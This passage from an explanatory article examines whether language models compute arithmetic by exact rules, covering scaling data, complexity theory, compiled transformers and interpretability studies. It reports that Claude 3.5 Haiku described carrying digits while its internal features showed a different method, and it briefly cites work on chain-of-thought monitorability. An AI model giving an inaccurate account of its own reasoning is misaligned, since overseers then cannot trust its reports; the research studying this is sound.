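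The growing horizons are weaker evidence of rules than Sato suggests. Sato argues that memorised answers leave gaps at random, which keeps the horizon short, so a growing horizon suggests that the model has learned rules. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every product up to 20 × 20 right while getting about a quarter of all products up to 99 × 99 wrong. This would have been practically impossible if its errors were scattered at random, so they must already have clustered among larger numbers, even though Sato attributes this model's answers to memory. Memory alone could produce such a cluster, because small products are more common in text.

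Sato also counted how often each multiplication appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and compared this with whether the models got it right. The rank correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. Much of that drop occurs because the largest model gets nearly everything right, which limits how high the correlation can be. The maximum possible correlation is about 0.86 when 45% of answers are wrong, as for the smallest model, and about 0.21 when 1.4% are wrong, as for the largest. As a share of these maximums, the correlation fell much less steeply, from 31% to 18%.

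The errors also changed. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. These answers have the correct last digit, as they would after a slip in long multiplication. But a model could also produce them by combining a rough estimate of the product with a memorized last digit, which for 34 × 29 depends only on 4 × 9.

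Products that involve carrying are harder for people, and Sato found that they also became relatively harder for the models as they grew. This is probably the best evidence that the models calculate, but longer numbers involve carrying more often, and Sato didn't separate the effect of carrying from that of length.

Together, the results make it likely that larger models depend less on having seen a particular product before, but they don't show that the models use anything like the procedure taught in school.

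### What scale alone has bought

The Qwen2.5 models give the cleanest comparison here because they differ mainly in size. Going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters cut the error rate on products up to 99 × 99 from 24% to 1.4%. This 48-fold increase in parameters less than tripled the average horizon. If that pace continued, doubling the horizon would take about 14 times as many parameters. The last step, from 32 to 72 billion parameters, helped least, with 140 errors before and 141 after.

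Comparisons across companies or generations don't isolate the effect of size, because developers change other things too. GPT-5.5 scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.2 on four-digit multiplication, but the scores don't show whether a larger network, different training data or practice on arithmetic caused the improvement.

Kreitner and colleagues' own model multiplied accurately despite its small size. It had 117 million parameters, fewer than a thousandth of GPT-3's, and they trained it heavily on number problems. Each number entered and left the network as one token built from its binary digits. The model got 97.8% of multiplications right, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 14.2% on the same kind of problems. A network of the same size got 29.0% with ordinary tokens and 78.4% with one token per decimal digit. The small model is specialized for number problems, though, and it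 still struggled to average a list of numbers.

How well a general-purpose model predicts text seems to be the best predictor of how well it reasons without writing out its steps. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation in a December forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Gwern predicted roughly this relationship in 2020.

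Developers can lower the loss with a bigger network and more text, but also with better text or a better design. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning too. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the text through the same layers more than once. This design lets a model do more computation before each token without more parameters, so even a perfect score on direct multiplication wouldn't show that size was the cause.

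## Can a transformer carry out an exact procedure in principle?

Looping gets around a limit of every ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds more parallel work but no more sequential steps. A procedure in which each step needs the previous step's result can therefore require more sequential steps than the layers provide. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely which procedures may exceed this limit, and what changes when the model can write down intermediate results.

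### What fixed depth allows

Long addition has a shortcut that avoids this kind of procedure, even though carries travel from right to left. A column receives a carry if the nearest column to its right whose sum isn't 9 has a sum of 10 or more. In 3,958 + 1,045, the columns add up to 4, 9, 9 and 13. For the thousands column, the nearest such column is the ones column, with 13, so the thousands digit is 5 and the total is 5,003. Every column can be checked at the same time, so longer numbers don't need more successive steps.

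Complexity theorists call the class of problems with shortcuts like this TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the longest path through the circuit must stay the same length however long the input is.

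Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0 in one forward pass. For an input of n tokens, they allow each number some multiple of log n bits, which is about what it takes to store a position in the text. Numbering GPT-3's 2,048 positions takes 11 bits, and real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, so the assumption is fairly realistic for inputs of that size. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer is confined to AC0, a smaller class without majority gates, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

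TC0 includes multiplication and, as Sah (2026) notes in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, even division. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound therefore can't explain why current models fail to multiply five-digit numbers directly. The bound doesn't guarantee success either. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers are known to cover all of TC0 only if the lists of numbers they keep at each position can get longer as the input does.

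The problems thought to lie outside TC0 include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a forward pass can't solve these for inputs of every length, but this rests on unproved conjectures. Nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Ruling out the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus, doesn't require a conjecture. Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal's follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), places transformers inside that version. All these results apply to inputs above some length, which they don't specify.

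### Five cups and a ball

Suppose five cups stand at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then those at 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to 2, then to 5, stays at 5 during the third swap, and ends at 3. A network that followed one swap per layer could follow at most 96 swaps if it had 96 layers, as GPT-3 does.

The transformer could use fewer layers by combining swaps before it knows where the ball is. The first two swaps together move 1 to 5, 2 to 1 and 5 to 2. The last two move 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3. Joining these two results sends 1 to 5 and then to 3, as before. Four swaps take two rounds of pairing, 1,024 take ten, and a million take twenty. Each doubling of the number of swaps adds only one round, but a long enough sequence will still need more layers than any fixed number allows with this method.

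With two cups, the shortcut is to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups. Nobody knows one for five, and finding one would prove that TC0 equals NC1, a class most theorists believe is larger.

In practice, the depth limit is loose. If each round of pairing took two layers, 96 layers would be enough for 2⁴⁸ swaps, more than any text could list. A large model that loses track of the ball after a few dozen swaps, well within this limit, either hasn't learned the pairing method or carries it out imprecisely.

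### The composition argument

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes a two-step problem that is difficult for a single transformer layer. A prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Attention at the word "John" can retrieve the fact that his mother is Helen, but the same layer can't then use that result to look up Helen's profession. It would have to retrieve the professions of everyone who might be his mother.

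The proof turns this into a conversation. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. With n people and n possible professions, Faye needs n log₂ n bits to send the whole list. If she sends fewer, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier will get some question wrong. In a transformer layer, the message is what attention collects from Faye's part of the prompt. A layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, working in parallel. If there are H heads, each returning d numbers of p bits, the message has H(d + 1)p bits, where the extra number is needed to compute a weighted average. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts whenever

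H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads that return 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is about 198,000 bits, so the proof applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people. Even when the heads return just half the bits needed, the proof shows only that the error rate is at least one in six.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this proof doesn't work for networks with several layers, for which they relied on unproved conjectures. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) then proved without conjectures that a network with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough for the network's size. The best reply to the argument is in the same paper, which shows that one additional layer makes the task easy for a small network, as does letting a one-layer network write down each intermediate result.

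The theorem also applies only to extremely long prompts. It requires Hdp to be at most n raised to the power 1/2^(4L), where n is now the length of the prompt. For a two-layer network with Hdp = 10,000, n would have to be at least 10¹⁰²⁴ tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reported in January 2025 that some compositional problems would always be beyond language models. That holds for a network of fixed size that answers directly while the problems keep growing, but it doesn't explain why a model gets a short question wrong, such as who someone's grandmother is. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, also point out that current models write out intermediate steps, and they attribute errors on long tasks to the buildup of small inaccuracies in attention.

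### Writing down the steps

A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces "2, 5, 5, 3" in the example above. Each forward pass only has to read the last position, find the next swap in the list and work out the new position. The next pass can read the new position from the text, so the number of steps in the calculation can grow with the length of the text.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects what it can compute.

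| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need working memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain of thought adds little in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify any specific reasoning problem that log n steps would help with, where n is the input length. Tracking cups as they are swapped takes roughly one token per swap.

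Transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved, without relying on any conjecture, that if a transformer may write about r tokens, where r is at least n, then raising the limit to r^1.01 always lets it solve some problem it couldn't solve before. Earlier results had translated chains of thought into ordinary computer time and back, but the translation added so many steps that it could only show that t⁹ tokens are better than t. Le and colleagues closed most of this gap by adding dummy symbols to the input, an old technique in complexity theory that they had to rework for attention.

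### A small machine run as tokens

The proofs work by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short table of rules. For example, these rules make a machine that counts in binary:

- In the state "carry", if the cell holds 1, write 0, move left and stay in "carry". If it holds 0, write 1, move right and change to "return".
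- In the state "return", leave the cell as it is and move right. If the cell is blank, move left instead and change to "carry".

The tape starts with 0 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, which is one in binary. The head starts at cell 2 in the state "carry".

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | the input | 0, left, carry |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | the input | 1, right, return |
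| 3 | 2 | 0 | step 1 | 0, right, return |
| 4 | 3 | blank | nothing written there | blank, left, carry |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | step 3 | 1, right, return |

After step 2 the tape reads 10, which is two in binary, and after step 5 it reads 11, which is three. Each token the transformer generates records only the symbol written at that step, the direction of the move and the new state, not the whole tape.

To produce the fifth token, the network first adds up the earlier moves. The moves left, right, right and left lead from cell 2 back to cell 2. Attention then finds the most recent step at cell 2, which was step 3, and copies the 0 written there. Finally, a small neural network applies the rule for "carry" and 0. Step 5,000 would take the same three operations and the same number of layers.

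Imitating a Turing machine is a slow way to run a program, because the machine's head has to move along the tape to reach the data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a construction that fetches data directly from numbered memory addresses. Each line of the program has its own group of attention heads. All the groups fetch their data at once, and the network uses only the data for the current line.

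### What "Turing-complete" requires

A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. The first proofs that transformers are Turing-complete assumed unlimited numerical precision and "hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the best-matching positions. Real models compute attention weights with softmax, the formula given earlier for token probabilities, which gives every position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that covers softmax attention with numerical precision whose bit count grows only as log n.

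These results still require unlimited output, a context window that can hold all of it, and numerical precision that increases as the text gets longer. No actual model meets these conditions, because real models have a fixed number format and a limited context window, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens. A laptop can reuse its finite memory, but the transformer in the example uses up a token of context for every step, even if the tape has only three cells.

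### Transformers with compiled weights

A compiler can translate a program into these weights without training. Tracr, released in 2023, does this for programs in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute. In the same year, Giannou and colleagues' *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* described weights that emulate a simple computer when the network runs in a loop, with both the program and its memory in the input. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents a compiler from Turing machines to working transformers and tests it on randomly generated machines.

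In March 2026, the company Percepta built a much more practical version. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports that this transformer runs programs written in C for millions of steps within seconds. It has only seven layers and 36 numbers at each position, according to *Loom* (2026). Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which C can be translated. The transformer receives the program as tokens and writes a growing record of the program's execution.

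Later projects put compiled machinery inside existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several, including two that build a processor into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and one that builds in a file system. Sah added arithmetic circuits to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and to Qwen 3.5 4B. He widened each network and calculated the new weights directly, without training. The circuits add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, with tighter limits for multiplication. In a test of 1,200 problems, Qwen got every answer right and Granite got 99.17% right.

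In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models read a game's source code and wrote the weights of a small network to play it. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Each model also wrote ordinary programs, which played better than its networks.

Compiled transformers prove that there are weights that carry out a procedure exactly, including in networks no bigger than those people already use. They don't show that training a model to predict text produces such weights. In Percepta's network and Sah's circuits, a person worked out the algorithm and a compiler translated it into weights.

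### Blurred attention and rounding

In the binary counter, attention must pick out exactly one earlier token, which softmax makes harder as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, with ordinary softmax at a temperature of 1, no token among n can get an attention weight greater than e^δ/n if the head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ. In a model with fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary, δ cannot exceed a fixed limit, so every token's attention weight must shrink towards zero as n grows. The head then returns a blend of many tokens instead of the one the counter requires.

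How soon attention blurs depends on δ, the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across all heads in Google's Gemma 2B as it processed about 4,000 tokens of code. In the best case, the right token has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, which gives the right token a weight of e^δ/(e^δ + n − 1) among n tokens. With δ at 5.69, this weight falls to one half at about 300 tokens and to 7% at 4,000. But the sharpest head had a δ of 14.78, which in the best case would keep the weight above one half for up to 2.6 million tokens. Blurring is inevitable as the input grows without limit, but a model with a few sharp heads could avoid it at any length in use today.

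Veličković and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature inside attention when a head's weights are spread too widely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a formula called entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores are far enough below the highest.

Rounding is a separate difficulty. Attention computes averages, so when the network adds up the machine's moves, it gets the head's position divided by the number of tokens so far. Merrill and Sabharwal handle the division by representing position x as the direction of an arrow from (0, 0) to (x, 1). Dividing both coordinates by the same number leaves the direction unchanged, so two positions are equal if and only if their arrows point the same way. This always works in exact arithmetic, but the match score between cells 10 and 11 is 0.99996, compared with 1 for a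 perfect match, and the 16-bit format BF16 rounds both scores to 1. Constructions that store positions as binary digits avoid this particular problem.

To decide on a carry, Sah's circuits have to distinguish neighbouring whole numbers, so their error must stay below 0.5. He calculated that in 32-bit arithmetic the error stays below 0.15 for every value up to 81, the largest his guarantee covers. In BF16, the worst-case error exceeds 0.5 for values above 28. Granite gave its ten wrong answers when the circuit ran in BF16, and gave none when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

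### Finding the weights by training

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well. Haotian Ye, who helped prove a similar result about chain of thought, gave the same warning to Quanta Magazine.

To compare the two routes on the same models, Sah trained small add-on modules on 12,800 arithmetic examples instead of adding circuits. Granite then got 42.2% of the six-digit problems right and Qwen 61.7%. The training lasted only 400 steps, so this shows only that a modest effort isn't enough. Kreitner and colleagues' small network multiplied much longer numbers accurately after heavy training. The order of the examples can matter as well. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that training succeeds on a function-composition task when the data progress from easy cases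 to hard ones.

A high score also doesn't show that training has found an exact procedure. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) trained transformers with a restricted design that made it possible to convert them into readable Python code, then checked the code over a defined set of inputs instead of a random sample. Some programs that had answered every sampled test question correctly failed on other valid inputs.

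## What does a trained model compute when it does arithmetic?

A network can score well despite gaps in what it has learned, so researchers also examine the intermediate numbers it computes. They have worked out almost completely how some small networks do one kind of addition. In general language models, they have found several overlapping mechanisms but disagree about whether these amount to a rule.

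### Adding with angles

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 10 + 4 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

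The network turns each number into the angle of a clock hand. One hand makes 14 full turns in 113 hours, so each hour moves it by 14/113 of a circle. The network represents the angles x and y of the two numbers by their sines and cosines, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the hand's position for the sum. The last part of the network compares that position with the hand's position for each possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 if they match and less otherwise.

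One hand is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The answer to 100 + 30 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. On the hand that makes 14 turns, 17 scores 1, but 9 and 25 score 0.998, because eight hours bring that hand almost exactly back to where it started. The network therefore adds up the scores from five hands, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, 25 scores 1.4 and 18 scores −2.

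Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means disabling part of a network. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five hands' frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. When they replaced the network's output scores with the cosine formula, its loss on unseen sums fell by four fifths.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how a small transformer accurately added six-digit numbers. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. It used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

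### Grokking

Nanda's network soon got all its training sums right but still did poorly on unseen ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had named this kind of late jump grokking.

The change inside the network was gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked it throughout training by measuring how well the network did with only the five key frequencies and how well it did without them. At first the network memorised its training sums. Then the trigonometric method slowly grew stronger while the memorised answers were still there. Finally, weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this last phase, after the network had learned the method. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, grokking did not occur. *Explaining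 grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats modular addition as a contest between a mechanism that memorises and one that generalises.

So ordinary training can produce an exact rule, which the critics who spoke of interpolation doubted. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The network was trained on nearly a third of all possible sums, whereas no language model is trained on more than a tiny fraction of ten-digit ones. The rule also covers only 113 numbers, each with its own token, and the network cannot take any other number as input. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that small networks can learn a qualitatively different method under different training settings.

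### Many small rules

General language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four of these models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They chose problems whose answers were single tokens, so one forward pass had to produce the whole answer.

Researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the model matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of a single component with the stored one. If this makes 38 more likely relative to 158, that component matters for the answer. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and the small neural networks in the later layers then produce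 the answer.

A second method, probing, supported this. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the internal values of Llama 3 8B. The probes were accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons, the units that make up these small networks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to get the answers right. Most responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to results with a certain remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

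Such neurons can together pick out one answer even though none of them calculates it. For 226 − 68, for example, some neurons might promote results from 150 to 180, others even results, and others results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet all three conditions, and a few neurons that promote a narrower range can single out 158.

When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other types still supported the right answer, which is partly why accuracy did not fall to zero. With no neurons disabled, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

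In Pythia, the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance 23,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, the earliest stage at which it did arithmetic well. The final set of heuristics developed gradually from there, and nothing like grokking appeared during training.

### Circles, lines and digits

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers from 0 to 99 when adding them. In all three models, a number has a position on a line, which reflects its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

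GPT-J represents each token with 4,096 values. For one of the two numbers being added, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these values with a reconstruction that used only the four circles and the line. At best, the reconstruction raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's own values. They also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a token.

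This resembles the clock-hand method, but the researchers could not find the step in which the model applies the trigonometric identities. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although Llama gets 98% of these sums right and the other two get about 80%.

Circles probably help because the model's internal values are imprecise, and a small error in position matters less on a circle with only ten points than on a line with 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost perfectly in order. Adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

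Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, instead found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. ("Modular" here means made of separate modules.) They looked for neurons whose activity depended on one of these digits, then swapped one group's values between two problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Replacing the units neurons' values in the first problem with those from the second changed the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

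These experiments avoided carries. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the values of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The swap mostly favoured 572 over 582, so it changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens. Carries therefore seem to depend on some other part of the model, which the researchers didn't identify. Together, the digit groups also contained about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B, so a swap replaces much more than a small, specialised circuit.

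### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in use at the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) considered single neurons too hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. They instead trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", which more often respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing features in the real model.

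For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest the estimate of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this account, the model never carries a one. The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. An estimate of 88, for example, would have given 85.

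When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. But the features showed the same two paths as before. Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and training separately shaped how it adds, so its description is poor evidence of what it computes.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responds in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It responds in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. It also responds in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it there with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model has memorised the table for adding single digits, as most people have. A memorised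 answer to "36 + 59" could not produce these results.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The two paths may therefore be tidier than what the model does on most sums.

### Where wrong answers come from

A model that combines an estimate with an exact last digit should sometimes miss by exactly 10, and GPT-J often does. When it gave a wrong number for a two-digit sum, that number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The scores GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which makes the lower one more likely. Forgotten carries do not seem to be the cause, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found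 that sums with a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the others.

Longer sums produce a different error. Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that wrong digits in ten-digit additions are often off by one, mostly where the lower digits add up to just under or just over what causes a carry. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, just short of a carry into the next column. If a network represents only the approximate size of the lower digits, a little noise can make it add a carry that isn't there or miss one that is.

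*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) looked for the same pattern in multiplication. It tested five small models on 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits times four, which the models answered directly. Errors did not cluster around carries as they do in addition. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, which got 56.4% of the problems right, showed the clearest pattern. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It wrote a wrong tens digit 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong and correct digits were both odd or both even. Chance would give 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits are odd or even like the correct one. A typical wrong answer to 47 × 36, which is 1,692, would therefore be 1,672 rather than 1,682.

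Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more robustly than its exact value. For the tens digit, the model could do this by tracking the product's last digit and the product's remainder after division by 4, which together determine the tens digit's parity. The study covered only the model's answers, and nobody has looked inside the model to check. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one, as in long additions, so their parity was wrong too.

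The odd-even pattern is not a general property of language models. It was weaker, at 69.5%, in the still smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, although that model got more problems right. Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B were at chance, but they made so many mistakes that a pattern might have been hard to see.

A model's internal activations can contain information about the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations as it added three-digit numbers, using a set of sums half of which it got wrong. In the last layers, one probe predicted the first digit the model would write and another predicted the correct first digit, both with more than 90% accuracy.

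The second probe might have done the addition itself. To test this, the researchers trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers, which worked 88% to 100% of the time. If a probe could add those digits, it should also have been able to produce the correct answer at that layer, but none did so reliably. The researchers cautiously suggest that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and doesn't always use it.

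Probes could also predict whether the model was about to make a mistake, with over 90% accuracy on plain sums and about 85% on the steps of word problems. But when the researchers prompted the model to redo 178 wrong steps that a probe had flagged, it fixed at most 12% of them.

### No rule, or a rule in pieces?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers to do arithmetic, and that improving their arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied two of the same models, conclude that language models learn complex mathematical algorithms from training on ordinary text.

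Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 is a heuristic on its own, but it can also be part of a circular representation that repeats every 10. Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that a neuron for results between 200 and 290 may belong to a group of neurons for the hundreds digit. Partial facts can also combine into an exact procedure, because a correct last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the answer always determine the right sum.

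A mechanism can also look more complicated than it is. Small networks grok modular multiplication too, but earlier researchers found no simple structure in how they do it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those researchers had used an analysis tool suited to addition. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying these numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and the networks do that addition with a few frequencies, much as other networks do modular addition.

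The better evidence against a complete rule is that the patterns found in language models' neurons have gaps. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted curves, the model kept only about 75% of its performance. In the modular network, by contrast, the formula did better than the network's own scores.

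Long addition applies one rule to every column, but Llama 3 8B mostly uses different neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. This is more like an electronic adder with separate wiring for each digit than a program with a loop. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B also relies on different attention heads depending on how many digits the two numbers have, and does better when the longer number comes first. They take this as a sign that the model has no general method. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Gemma reads one digit per token and its heads have to fetch digits from different places when the lengths change. They also did not patch the small neural networks, where other studies locate most of the calculation.

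Researchers could separate the two readings by replacing the whole mechanism in a general model with an exact formula, as Nanda and colleagues did. Accuracy should hold or rise if the neurons are carrying out a rule imperfectly, and fall if many of them handle particular cases that the formula leaves out. Researchers could also work out the mechanism on some sums and test whether it predicts which other sums the model will get wrong. It would also help to know whether the neurons that add the tens in a two-digit sum do the same job in a twenty-digit one.

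The models in these studies are small next to current ones, so the findings may not carry over. Most had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the largest open one had 70 billion, while Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. In Llama 3 70B, swapping digit groups worked in only 15% to 34% of additions, about half as often as in the 8-billion-parameter version, although both models answered all the test sums correctly. The larger model may also compute the answer in other ways that the swap doesn't affect. None of these researchers examined GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-397B, two of the best models at direct multiplication.

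## Do learned rules hold for longer inputs?

Anyone who knows the rule for addition can add two fifty-digit numbers on paper, because each extra column repeats the same step. A model that similarly gives correct answers on inputs longer than any in its training data shows what researchers call length generalization.

Outsiders don't know how long the training examples for commercial models were, so the clearest evidence comes from researchers who train a network themselves and then test it on inputs longer than any in its training data.

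### Fragments of a calculation

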